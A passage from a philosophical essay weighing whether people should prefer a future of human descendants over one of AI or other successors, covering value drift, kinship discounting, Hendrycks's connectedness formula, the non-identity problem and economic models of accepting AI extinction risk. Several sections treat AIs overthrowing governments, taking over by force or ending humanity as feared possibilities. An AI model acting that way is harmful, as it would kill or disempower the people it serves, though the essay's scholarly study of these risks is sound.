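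### Carlsmith's answer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI risk fear future AIs more than future humans, because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
2. Neither of these things is true.
3. Their greater fear is therefore arbitrary partiality towards an in-group.

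Carlsmith mainly disputes the second step. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the claim that AIs will have values like ours. Hanson also assumes that laws and social pressure will keep protecting humans once AIs hold most of the power. Fearing someone for being different isn't always prejudice, either. If Bob differs from you by liking murder, you have good reason to keep him away from power.

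Carlsmith finds the claim about human drift more interesting, and he grants it for the sake of argument. If the values of future humans will drift until the world they create is worthless from our point of view, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to worry about those humans as well as about AIs. Hanson's premise is therefore a reason to want more influence over the values of later generations, but not a reason to relax about AIs.

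This influence doesn't have to involve brainwashing. In Carlsmith's example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. Diverting the boulder doesn't brainwash Sally, because she never exists.

As Carlsmith reports it, Hanson replies that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not replace us with people more like themselves. Carlsmith answers that almost everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, and that even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad we had not interfered with it. He would ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection. If someone could convince Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would agree that preventing its abolition would have been a mistake.

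But this reassurance holds only if reason guided the change, which Hanson mostly denies. If the Greeks would still be horrified after full reflection, their example suggests that we would be horrified by our own future too. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified they would be, though he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about trying to control what later people value.

Carlsmith's answer is persuasive, but it gives people who care about shared values no reason to favour descendants just for being human. They would have to judge humans and machines alike by their values, and the result would depend heavily on how closely those values had to match their own.

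Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that human value is fragile, and that successors who lacked just one part of it, such as boredom, might spend eternity repeating a single perfect experience. In a later essay, Carlsmith replies that some of his own friends would be content with such a future, so if successors had to share every part of human value to count as our own, those friends would be outsiders too.

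Similar people can also want very different things once they have enough power. Classical utilitarians, who count both happiness and suffering, agree about most everyday choices with negative utilitarians, who aim only to reduce suffering. But if they could arrange the whole universe, classical utilitarians might fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might leave it empty. A strict enough demand for matching values would exclude everyone else, and perhaps even one's future self, since reading a book or falling in love can change a person's values. Carlsmith does not endorse this demand, and he thinks much of the problem comes from imagining that any one agent will have unlimited power.

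A commenter noted that ordinary population growth also adds people whose values differ from one's own, but doubted that anyone would be better off with 800 million people on Earth instead of 8 billion. A sensible shared-values criterion has to tolerate a good deal of difference, and it may then include some machines and aliens and exclude some humans.

### What "humanity" means

People who want "humanity" to continue may have any of these relations in mind. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns tests the simplest definition, all living members of *Homo sapiens*, against three disasters. In the first, a man and a woman survive but cannot rebuild the population; in the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason; and in the third, everyone lives a wretched life. Humans still exist in all three, but she thinks humanity would be over. She also cites a case of Frick's in which each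 generation starts from scratch, unaware that any earlier one existed. Frick says the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

These cases suggest that reason, culture and flourishing matter as well as species. But if only the first three mattered, humanity could continue without any humans. Bostrom accepts this, since he defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Ord would include any new moral agents that humans give rise to. Finneron-Burns disagrees with both and defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". On her definition, replacing everyone with uploads or AIs would be extinction, even if the machines could do everything humans can. Following Williams, she includes bodies because kinship with our own species matters to us.

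Read strictly, her definition also excludes biological descendants who have evolved into another species, because she uses "human" to mean *Homo sapiens*. She presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not regard that change as the end of humanity. Including flourishing in the definition also seems wrong, because a family whose members are all miserable is still a family, and anyone who loves them has all the more reason to help. Flourishing is better understood as something we want for our own kind than as a test of who belongs to it.

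Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, objects that the appeal to kinship is incomplete because people would need a strong enough reason why kinship should matter before they let it guide policy. Williams's argument offers no such reason to people who do not already feel the loyalty.

### Whether some AIs could be "us"

Sauchelli starts from theories of what each of us fundamentally is. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, so a non-biological AI could never be one of us. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self that persists through features such as memory, character, intentions and consciousness. If the right mental states can exist in a computer, people could survive being uploaded to one. Sauchelli thinks an AI that was never human might then count as one of us too, and that if only such AIs survived,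 we might not be extinct.

Animalists have trouble with evolution. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage causes all our descendants to evolve into a new species that still speaks some of our languages and enjoys our culture. He suspects that at least some writers on existential risk would say we had not gone extinct. An animalist could agree by widening the group to include organisms with the right connection to *Homo sapiens*, through ancestry and perhaps culture. But such an open-ended category may be a poor account of what we fundamentally are. It would also imply that people went extinct if, to save themselves, they gradually replaced everything but their brains or nervous systems with artificial parts, which many would regard as survival.

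Sauchelli doubts that AIs, at least current ones, can be part of "us", because he is not convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that characterises human identity. He adds that AIs outside the group might still deserve moral consideration, as some animals do.

The psychological approach is useful for deciding whether an upload would be the same person, but less so for deciding who belongs to our group. If having the right sort of conscious mind is enough to be one of us, friendly aliens could qualify as easily as AIs. "Us" would then mean something close to persons in general, and preferring persons in general gives nobody a reason to choose Home over Successor. To include machines raised in human culture but exclude the aliens, we would have to appeal to the machines' history with humans.

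### Alexander's conditions

Alexander would want AIs that took humanity's place to be conscious, to be many distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and to have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He would also prefer them not to take over by force. He does not expect all of this to come automatically. Any powerful AI would study physics because physics is useful, but music seems to be a by-product of how human brains developed, and an AI built for a single goal might have none.

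We can test whether these conditions express partiality or a global value by applying them to strangers. If one alien species were about to take over from another, with no humans involved, a fair judge of any species would want to know whether the newcomers were conscious and whether they planned to kill the others. Consciousness and the absence of force therefore look like matters of global value.

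Individuality and art are less clear. A hive mind might be happy, and beings without music might have pleasures that no human can imagine. If Alexander thinks a universe without individuals or art would be worse from anyone's point of view, he needs an argument for that claim about global value. If he would miss them mainly because humans love them, he is being partial to human values. He does not insist on human art, though. In his optimistic story, AI art may be as incomprehensible to us as James Joyce's *Ulysses* would be to a caveman, but still beautiful in its own way.

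None of the conditions mentions humans, so friendly aliens could meet them all. Someone might still rather leave the galaxy to machines that read Homer than to equally happy and curious aliens. That would be a group preference that goes beyond Alexander's list. His story also hints at this preference, since its robots and cyborgs remember their human ancestors fondly.

### Facts about drift and choices about what to care about

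Some of the dispute between Hanson and Carlsmith is about facts. Historians could investigate how far human values have changed and how often arguments caused the change. Researchers could study whether AIs trained on human culture share human values, and whether they keep them as they gain power. For people who care about shared values, the answers would largely determine which successors count as their own.

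A simple model shows how much could depend on the rate of drift. Suppose that human descendants keep 99% of their remaining agreement with us in each generation. AIs start with only 80% agreement but keep 99.5% of it over the same period. After 10 generations, the humans are still closer to us, with about 90% agreement to the AIs' 76%. The AIs become closer in the 45th generation, when both are at about 64%, and stay closer after that. If the AIs drifted as fast as the humans, they would never catch up. Nobody knows the real figures, and a single number may not be able to measure agreement in values.

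If someone cares about descent, these figures do not change who belongs to her group. She might be sorry to learn that her descendants will be cruel, but they would still be her descendants. No discovery about drift could show that she ought to care about shared values instead.

She can still examine her preference by imagining successors who have some of these relations to her but not others. If she would rather leave the world to kind machines than to cruel great-grandchildren, she cares about values more than she had thought. Another person might choose the great-grandchildren and hope that the next generation would turn out better.

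## How strongly, and for how long, one's own should count

Deciding who belongs to one's group does not settle how much belonging should count. Suppose someone regards the 10 billion descendants in the Home future as her own and the 20 billion successors as strangers. Her preference for Home could take several forms, which lead to very different choices as the numbers grow.

### A multiplier, a fixed value or a permission

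She might multiply her descendants' welfare by some number m. Home is then worth m × 500 billion to her and Successor 1,200 billion, so she prefers Home if m is more than 2.4.

She might instead put a fixed value, F, on her group's survival, however many members it has. Home is then worth 500 billion plus F, and she prefers it if F is more than 700 billion.

Or she might accept the impartial ranking but claim that she is permitted to depart from it. In 1982 Samuel Scheffler defended an agent-centred prerogative, which allows a person to give her own interests and projects extra weight, up to a limit. If the limit is ten, she may turn down an option that is better overall as long as the gain to others would be no more than ten times her own loss. If the 8 billion people now alive acted together, they could choose Home provided that losing the human future would mean a loss of at least 8.75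 units for each of them, because 8 billion × 8.75 × 10 is 700 billion. They fare equally well in both futures, so the loss would have to be to their projects rather than their welfare.

The table gives the amount each form needs to favour or permit Home, first in the original example and then with populations a thousand times larger.

| Form of preference | Original example | Only Successor is larger | Both futures are larger |
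|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on descendants' welfare | More than 2.4 | More than 2,400 | More than 2.4 |
| Fixed value for survival | More than 700 billion | More than 1,199,500 billion | More than 700,000 billion |
| Permission with a limit of ten: cost to each person now alive | At least 8.75 | At least 14,994 | At least 8,750 |

A multiplier of 2,400 means denying one unit of welfare to each of 2,400 successors to give one descendant one unit. Someone who counts a descendant as much as ten strangers, or even a hundred, would choose the larger Successor. But if both futures grow together, a multiplier of 2.4 is still enough to favor the descendants.

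A fixed value doesn't grow with the populations in this way. If F is 1,000 billion, it is easily enough to favor Home in the original example but makes little difference when both populations are a thousand times larger. When both are a thousand times smaller, it is more than 800 times the entire welfare of Successor. The preference is therefore strongest when the fewest lives are at stake, which is hard to defend. She could avoid this by holding that no amount of welfare can outweigh her group's survival, but then she would have to accept any amount of suffering among outsiders to make that survival even slightly more likely.

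The permission also stops applying when too much welfare is at stake. A loss of 14,994 units is about 300 times the welfare of a whole life in Home, and it is hard to believe that the failure of anyone's projects could matter that much to them. Defenders of the permission could extend it to descendants' welfare, so that people may count each descendant as up to ten strangers. That would permit Home in the original example, but not when Successor alone is a thousand times larger.

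### Discounting for kinship

A single multiplier treats all descendants alike, though most people care more about their children than about their great-great-grandchildren. Economists have considered whether such differences could justify giving less weight to later generations in climate policy. They work with a social discount rate, the lowest riskless return a project must earn to be worth paying for out of present consumption. Frank Ramsey's formula for it is

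r = δ + ηg,

where r is the discount rate and g is the rate at which consumption grows. The parameter η measures aversion to inequality in consumption between different times, so ηg gives extra returns less weight if later people will be richer. The rate of pure time preference, δ, reduces the weight of people's welfare itself the later it comes. William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% a year. Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1%, and only to allow for the risk of extinction. A unit of welfare a century from now counts as about 0.23 units on Nordhaus's figure and 0.90 on Stern's.

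Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference. Simon Caney argues, for example, that a person's place in time makes her no less deserving and her needs no less pressing. Mogensen (2019) replies in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* that a person can care more about some people, as he does about his wife, without giving everyone else a lower moral status. Present people could likewise have agent-relative reasons to favour the generations closest to them.

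Mogensen calls this idea discounting for kinship. The economists Kenneth Arrow, Thomas Schelling, and Wilfred Beckerman with Cameron Hepburn had already raised it. Stern rejected pure time preference, but he called this the only ethical argument with "some traction" for a positive δ, the rate of pure time preference. The next generation will be our children, nephews and nieces, the one after that our grandchildren and their cousins, and the tie weakens with each generation. Mogensen counts any family relationship that justifies partiality as kinship, whether or not it is biological. Distance in time is only a rough guide to distance in kinship.

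Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, granted that common sense might support a discount of this kind but denied that it could justify the standard practice, because a standard rate reduces the weight of later effects forever. He allowed that perhaps we should care more about our children than our grandchildren, but he doubted that we should care more about the fifteenth generation than the sixteenth. He also thought that the discount should not apply to grave harms. If the United States government expected fallout from nuclear tests to kill several people, it should not move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that foreigners would die instead of Americans.

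Mogensen answers the point about harms with the example of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless you divert it towards one. Diverting it may be permissible, but your reasons against doing so would be much stronger if the one were your own child. He adds that because large policies change who will be born, some philosophers deny that such policies can harm people centuries from now. But the trolley example shows only that kinship can give someone extra protection. To justify moving the tests, it would have to show that strangers have less protection than they otherwise would.

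Mogensen accepts that the discount must level off. Kinship gives descendants a bonus on top of the concern that people owe to anyone, and only the bonus shrinks. Suppose a stranger counts as 1 and a child as 10, and the bonus of 9 halves with each generation. A grandchild then counts as 5.5, a great-grandchild as 3.25 and a great-great-grandchild as about 2.1. These weights would be enough to prefer Home if its inhabitants were our great-grandchildren, but not if they were our great-great-grandchildren. Even if a child counted as 500 strangers, by the tenth generation the weight would fall below the 2.4 needed to prefer Home.

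A discount rate that falls over time can also lead people to reverse their plans. With the same weights, suppose the present generation can give either 10 units to the tenth generation or 12 to the eleventh. Both are so distant that their bonuses hardly count, so it chooses the larger gain. But the ninth generation will value the 10 units for its children at 10 × 10 = 100 and the 12 units for its grandchildren at 12 × 5.5 = 66, so it will want to undo the plan. John Broome considers such policymaking incompatible with rational agency. Mogensen answers that one person who believes both a claim and its denial is inconsistent, but two people who disagree are not. A society consists of different people at different times, and they have different children.

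*Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) illustrates how even one person's duties can change in this way. A man sets up a foundation for a museum of his wife's archaeological discoveries. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die and that he will marry a cancer researcher, to whom he will then owe more. So he has some reason now to write a charter he cannot change later. People who want humanity to last might similarly have reason to bind later generations, though those generations could reasonably object.

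### How far the discount can fall

Lloyd defends a different kind of discounting, in which closeness in time itself strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. He imagines someone who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days and the other 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people he asked would save the 5,000.

Some survey evidence supports each side. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick that Lloyd discusses, the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives in a century to be as good as one that saved 100 lives this year. That implies a discount of about 1.2% a year. But 64% also said that a death from pollution in a century would be just as bad as one next year. Frederick warned that asking people to compare present and future lives may itself suggest that the future ones should count for less.

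Lloyd favours discounting, but thinks the weight given to future people must level off above zero. At any constant rate, there is some date after which saving one person today counts for more than saving a billion people then. At 1.5%, this happens after about 1,400 years. Lloyd finds that extremely implausible, however distant the date, though he notes that some writers might disagree. He explains the minimum by a general duty to save people, which holds even without a special relationship to strengthen it. The same explanation works for kinship, because the general duty also covers people who are not our relatives.

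Lloyd does not say how high the minimum should be, but Mogensen offers a way to estimate it. If a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger now alive, the minimum depends on how many such strangers one of us should be able to outweigh. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, people living in 500 years get a weight of 1/1,710. Accepting that weight means valuing a gain to one of us more than an equal gain to each of 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen thinks shows an "excessive degree of clan loyalty". He finds it plausible that, leaving aside the risk of extinction, the weight should never fall below 1/500. By that standard, a multiplier of 2,400 is too high even for people now alive, and much too high for their remote descendants.

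A minimum of 1/500 also gives the future a lot of weight. If a policy gave one unit each to 10¹⁴ future people, the low estimate mentioned earlier, the benefit would count as 200 billion units, or 25 times a loss of one unit to each of the 8 billion people now alive. Arrow calculated that without pure time preference, the present generation should save at least two-thirds of its income, which he called an unacceptable strain. Discounting for kinship does not remove this worry. Mogensen notes that changing other assumptions, such as those about technical progress, might remove it, but he is open to the possibility that present people should make very great sacrifices.

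He also thinks that morality permits much more partiality among relatives than it requires. Common sense allows, but doesn't require, a parent to buy her child an expensive present instead of buying a cheaper one and giving the difference to children in extreme poverty. Buying the expensive present implies giving her own child hundreds or thousands of times the weight of a stranger. A parent who gave her child no extra weight might deserve criticism. But this permission is hard to reconcile with Mogensen's claim that 1,710 is excessive. Either common sense allows too much partiality when parents buy presents, or the limit for distant descendants could be lower than 1/500.

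### When the whole community decides

According to Mogensen, discounting for kinship has two further limits. First, it applies only to one's own descendants. Climate change will mainly harm people in developing countries. If a rich country must choose between cutting emissions to help future people in those countries and funding development to help people living there now, its citizens are mostly unrelated to either group, so kinship gives them no reason to favour the people alive now. Second, different people have different descendants, so there is no single discount rate for everyone to use.

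He argues that both limits weaken when the global community makes a decision together, as it might on climate policy. He imagines that Hiroko's son Kasei, Nadezhda's daughter Nikki and a stranger called Zoya are all drowning. The two parents can save exactly two of them, and only by working together. Neither parent has a reason of her own to prefer saving the other's child over Zoya. Yet it seems clear that together they have most reason to save Kasei and Nikki.

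The people now alive may similarly have a shared reason to favour the next generation, because its members will be their children. Every future human will descend from someone in this community, so the community can use one set of weights for each generation. The limit of 1,710 strangers should still apply, even though no human alive today is outside the community. Mogensen credits Alex Dietz with pointing out that there could have been outsiders, such as humans on other planets. Their absence is a matter of luck, which should not entitle us to discount future people more steeply.

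The inhabitants of Successor are in much the same position as Zoya, because nobody in the present community is related to them. Humanity therefore has a shared reason to choose Home, even if no individual has it alone. But that reason is only as strong as the kinship bonus, which on Mogensen's account shrinks over the generations.

### Counting descendants

A simple family tree makes this shrinking less certain. Relatedness halves with each generation, so a child shares half of a parent's genes, a grandchild a quarter on average, and a great-grandchild an eighth. But if everyone has two children, the number of descendants doubles each time. A woman has two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren. If she weights each of them by relatedness, the total weight of her kth generation of descendants is

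2ᵏ × 1/2ᵏ = 1.

If a woman and each of her descendants have two children, the tenth generation will have 1,024 people. Weighted by relatedness, each of them counts for only 1/1,024, but together they count for as much as her two children do. If everyone had three children, the total would grow by half each generation, and if everyone had one, it would halve. So a person who cares about relatives strictly in proportion to their relatedness can have as much reason to protect the tenth generation as the first, even without any general concern for strangers.

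The doubling cannot continue for long, because after 33 generations she would have about 8.6 billion descendants, more than the number of people now alive. If the population stays roughly constant, her descendants must eventually have children with one another, and many people will descend from her by several routes. If people from different regions and communities have enough children together, nearly everyone will eventually descend from every person alive today whose line has not died out by then.

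At that point, kinship no longer distinguishes between future humans. A woman in Peru and a man in Norway who are strangers today could have exactly the same descendants in the distant future. Kinship would give neither of them a reason to favour some of those descendants over others, though both could still favour them all over unrelated successors.

The arithmetic also creates a difficulty for Mogensen's view of the global community. A newborn has two parents, each related to her by a half, which adds up to 1. Someone ten generations after the people now alive has 1,024 places for them in her family tree, each contributing 1/1,024, which also adds up to 1. If the community added up its members' relatedness, every future human would be as closely related to it as its own children, so relatedness would give it no reason to discount later generations.

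Mogensen could reply that the community should consider its members' closest tie to a person instead of the sum of their ties, since a newborn is somebody's child and a person born ten generations later is at most a very remote descendant of anyone now alive. He could also say that the kinship that matters comes from raising and knowing people, not from shared genes. But he leaves open how a group's reasons derive from those of its members, and the answer affects whether humanity's attachment to its descendants fades at all. If ties are summed, a supporter of Home could hold that the attachment does not fade.

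### Concern graded by shared pattern

Instead of kinship, Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, grades concern by how much of a person's identity someone else carries. He developed the idea for AI systems, which people can copy, merge and update, and then applied it to humans. On his view, a person is a pattern of memories, values, relationships and traits, and parts of that pattern exist in other people. She should rank outcomes by

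S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …,

where w₁ is the first being's welfare and c₁, its connectedness, is the share of her pattern that it carries. An egoist sets c at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same c.

Hendrycks suggests measuring connectedness by dividing the credit for each piece of the pattern equally among those who carry it. Suppose a woman's pattern has ten equal pieces. Six are memories that only she has, two are memories she shares with her husband, and two are parts of a culture shared by a million people. Her own connectedness is just over 0.7 and her husband's is just over 0.1. Everyone else in that culture has 0.0000002. The shares add up to 1. The formula needs no separate discount for time, because information gets lost as people pass it on. Hendrycks infers that beings a million years from now will probably be alien to our pattern,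 and that we need not make great sacrifices for them.

Hendrycks considers this an improvement on Scheffler's prerogative, which treats partiality as a permitted departure from the ideal. He thinks partiality is the ideal, but his own estimates make it extreme. They give an only child a connectedness of 0.085 and all 7.8 billion foreign strangers together 0.0049. One unit of welfare for the child would count about 17 times as much as giving one unit to each of those strangers, all added together. Hendrycks calls the numbers illustrative, and he thinks people have further reasons, based on cooperation, not to harm strangers. But any formula that divides the credit for common humanity among billions of people will leave each of them with almost nothing. His formula also seems to undervalue a newly adopted baby, who has no shared history with her parents yet.

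Hendrycks claims that this way of measuring connectedness prevents humanity's replacement. He considers a community of N people with high welfare, and asks what happens if M newcomers join them who share only the generic part of the community's pattern. Call that part's share of the whole pattern q. The value of the outcome to the community changes by roughly

M/(N + M) × q × (newcomers' welfare − existing members' welfare).

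However large M becomes, the fraction M/(N + M) stays below 1, so numbers alone cannot produce unlimited value. Hendrycks also concludes that the change is negative, but only because he assumes that the newcomers' lives are barely worth living. The successors in our example are better off than the humans, so the change is positive. If q is 0.1 and 20 billion beings at 60 join 10 billion humans at 50, it is about 0.67. The part of his argument that makes newcomers a loss therefore counts against Home.

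Replacing a community is different from adding to it, because the distinctive parts of its pattern disappear. On Hendrycks's formula, a community that carries its whole pattern at a welfare of 50 is worth 50. Successors at 60 who carry a tenth of the pattern are worth 6, even if there are a thousand times as many of them. The formula therefore blocks replacement by large numbers of strangers, even at a scale where a multiplier of 1,000 would fail. It does not block replacement by successors who carry the whole pattern and live at 60, or by strangers who are happy enough, since a tenth of the pattern at a welfare above 500 would outweigh the original community.

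The inhabitants of Home will not keep all of today's pattern either. If they keep 30% of it and the successors have 10%, Home is worth 15 and Successor 6. But if the successors are machines raised in human culture and keep 40%, Successor is worth 24. Under Hendrycks's formula, the future that preserves more of the pattern is worth more, unless the inhabitants of the other are sufficiently happier. After a million years both shares may be close to zero, in which case the formula gives people alive today very little reason to prefer either future.

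## What group preference changes in population ethics

The 10 billion descendants in the Home future and the 20 billion beings in the Successor future do not exist yet, and the choice between the futures determines which of them ever will. Some philosophers doubt that such a choice can be better or worse for anybody.

### The non-identity problem

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, imagines that people today spend resources on trivial benefits for themselves instead of on limiting climate change, and that people living two thousand years later suffer for it. The later people seem to have a complaint, but a different policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, and after two thousand years none of the same individuals would exist. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not left them worse off, because without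 it they would never have lived. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Parfit gave its best-known statement in 1984.

On person-affecting views, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. A narrow version adds that existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. On this version, Successor's lead of 700 billion units doesn't make it better than Home, because the successors would lose nothing by never existing. Home is no better than Successor either, because the same is true of the descendants, and people now alive fare equally well in both futures. The view also implies that Home with descendants at a welfare level of 50 is no better than Home with different descendants at 5, which should trouble anyone who wants her descendants to live well.

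A wider person-affecting view counts coming into existence as a benefit to the person, which restores the impartial ranking. So neither the narrow nor the wide version supports Home by itself. On the narrow version, a preference for Home must come from the concerns of people now alive. Otherwise, it must come from the value of the group.

### Two sources for the preference

Under impartial aggregation, Home is the better future only if people now alive gain an enormous amount from the prospect of descendants, but on the narrow view almost any gain is enough. If Home gave each of the 8 billion people alive a thousandth of a unit more than Successor, the narrow view would rank it better by 8 million units, with no loss to offset the gain.

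But then the best future depends on what people now happen to want. If they came to prefer Successor or an empty universe by the same slight margin, that outcome would be best instead. The argument also assumes that someone's own life goes better when their wish about the distant future comes true, which Parfit's example of the sick stranger gives us reason to doubt. In the climate case, the argument correctly implies that a ruined climate would be bad, but for the odd reason that it would frustrate the wishes of people today who care about their descendants, and not because of what the descendants would go through.

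Appealing to the value of the group avoids the non-identity problem, because humanity is the same group whichever humans belong to it. Humanity survives in Home and ends in Successor. Someone who makes this appeal has to give up the narrow person-affecting view, unless she thinks humanity has a good of its own, as Nebel's proposal might allow. She also needs more than survival to explain what is wrong with ruining the climate, because humanity may survive that too. If she wants the group to do well, she must also decide how to combine the number of its members with their welfare, and the love of humanity that Scheffler describes does not settle this.

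### More members or better lives

Suppose she gives the welfare of everyone in her group a weight of 2. Creating a descendant with welfare 50 then counts for 100, and creating an outsider with welfare 60 counts for 60. She would also prefer creating a descendant with welfare 31 to creating the outsider, whose welfare would be nearly twice as high.

The weight applies to bad lives too. If someone doubles the weight of her own group, a descendant's life at −10 counts as −20, so she has twice as much reason to prevent it as to prevent an equally bad life among outsiders. If her group could expect only misery, she would have a stronger reason than an impartialist to want it to die out. A multiplier therefore reflects concern for the group's members, which is different from wanting the group to continue.

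Theories on which a larger total of welfare is always better already face what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people at 90 have a total of 900 billion, while a trillion people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 1,000 billion, so the second population is better. The same problem can arise within a group, and giving the group's welfare extra weight makes the conclusion easier to reach. Suppose a flourishing mixed world has 5 billion descendants and 5 billion outsiders, all at 80. If descendants' welfare has a weight of 2, this world is worth 800 + 400 = 1,200 billion. Each descendant at 1 counts as 2, so a world of more than 600 billion of them outranks the mixed world. The table shows how this number changes with the weight, and adds a world of 10 billion outsiders at 80 for comparison.

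| Weight on descendants | Descendants at 1 needed to match the mixed world | Descendants at 1 needed to match the outsiders' world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 billion | 800 billion |
| 2 | 600 billion | 400 billion |
| 10 | 440 billion | 80 billion |
| 100 | 404 billion | 8 billion |

If we count our descendants' welfare 100 times as much as outsiders', a future with a little over 8 billion descendants whose lives are barely good ranks above one with 10 billion flourishing outsiders. Many people who would like humanity to continue would not want it to if that meant barely good lives in place of flourishing ones.

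She could subtract some threshold, say 40, from each person's welfare, so that people at 1 would make the outcome worse. But people at 30 would make it worse too, even though they are glad to be alive. The threshold also lowers Home's relative value, because its inhabitants are only 10 above it while the successors are 20 above it. Descendants would need a weight of more than 4, rather than 2.4, for Home to rank higher.

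She might instead give the extra weight only to people who will exist whatever she does. Her group preference would then give her no reason to enlarge the group. It would also play no part in the choice between Home and Successor, because the existence of everyone in either future depends on what she chooses.

### The price of a fixed value

A fixed value for the group's survival gives her a reason to choose Home but not to enlarge it. Suppose that value is 1,000 billion, which is enough for her to prefer Home. Doubling the number of descendants adds the welfare of the extra people, but not another 1,000 billion. If she adds up welfare impartially, she still faces the ordinary repugnant conclusion, but her loyalty does not make it worse.

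However, a very small group may be enough to secure the fixed value. Suppose 10,000 humans live on a reserve in the Successor future, using resources that would otherwise support about as many successors. That future is worth roughly 2,200 billion to her, compared with 1,500 billion for Home. If she finds such a reserve a poor substitute, she wants more than the group's survival. She could require a large population, or one that runs its own affairs. If the value keeps rising with the number of members, she again has a reason to want the group to multiply. If it levels off, she has to say at what population, and any exact figure will look arbitrary.

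The fixed value can also outweigh great suffering. If each of the 10,000 humans had a welfare of −100, their misery would subtract only 1 million units, and she would still want to keep the group going.

The length of survival raises a similar difficulty. If survival has the same value however long it lasts, she has no special reason to want humanity to last a million years rather than a thousand. But suppose each century of survival adds 1,000 billion. Four centuries, each with a billion people at welfare level 1, are then worth 4,004 billion, while two centuries, each with 10 billion people at level 90, are worth 3,800 billion, so she would prefer the longer and much poorer history. Giving survival a fixed value removes the reason to have more people, but it can create a reason to prolong the group at the expense of the people in it.

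### People now alive and the species

Loyalty to people now alive can conflict with loyalty to the species. The species could survive a disaster that killed most living people but left enough survivors to rebuild, while it would die out if everyone now alive lived a long, happy life but had no children. The two loyalties also conflict over gambles that could greatly benefit living people but carry some risk of extinction. Most recent work on such gambles concerns advanced AI.

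In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett finds concern for existing people more compelling than concern for preserving the species, and he counts the benefits they would miss as a reason against delaying AI. Elsewhere he suggests that delay makes sense for people who put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity above about 50%, or who are unusually averse to risk. For people who put it below about 15%, he thinks faster development is the better choice from a personal point of view.

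The economist Chad Jones has worked out this kind of gamble in detail. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, g the growth rate and δ the annual risk. People should keep using the AI as long as

v < g/δ = 10%/1% = 10.

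In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6 and it makes sense to start. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less, and v rises. They should stop when v reaches 10.

The stopping point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, people should continue for 40 years, with consumption up 55-fold and a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start. Jones says he made up the two annual risk figures for illustration, so these results show what the answer depends on and do not estimate a safe level of risk.

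Future generations do not change the answer in this simple model, because they share the higher consumption as well as the risk. Loyalty to the species can change it. If someone also values each year of humanity's survival, apart from anyone's welfare, as much as four years of consumption per person, then v starts at 10 instead of 6 for her, and the AI is not worth using at all.

Medical progress raises the risk that people would accept, because longer lives are the same kind of good they stand to lose. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) finds that even people with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25% in exchange for halving mortality. Each of them cares only about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or AI. But someone loyal to the species would care a great deal about the cause, since people who die of cancer leave other humans behind.

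Concern for living people still supports a good deal of caution. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. If that risk arises within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% can be worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. People with either loyalty can therefore support paying for safety research and still disagree about delay.

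### Bostrom's model of timing

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets aside the utilitarian perspective of *Astronomical Waste* and asks what follows if only the interests of existing people count. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises their life expectancy when

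(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If people would gain only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the limit drops to 33%.

Besides launching now or never, people could wait, since safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. In the model, about 2.5% of the population dies in each year of waiting. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the first year of waiting removes about two percentage points. That is barely worth the deaths, so the best delay is short. The table gives some of the delays in the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted online for discussion, all at this rate of safety progress. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above and adds one.

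| Assumption | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
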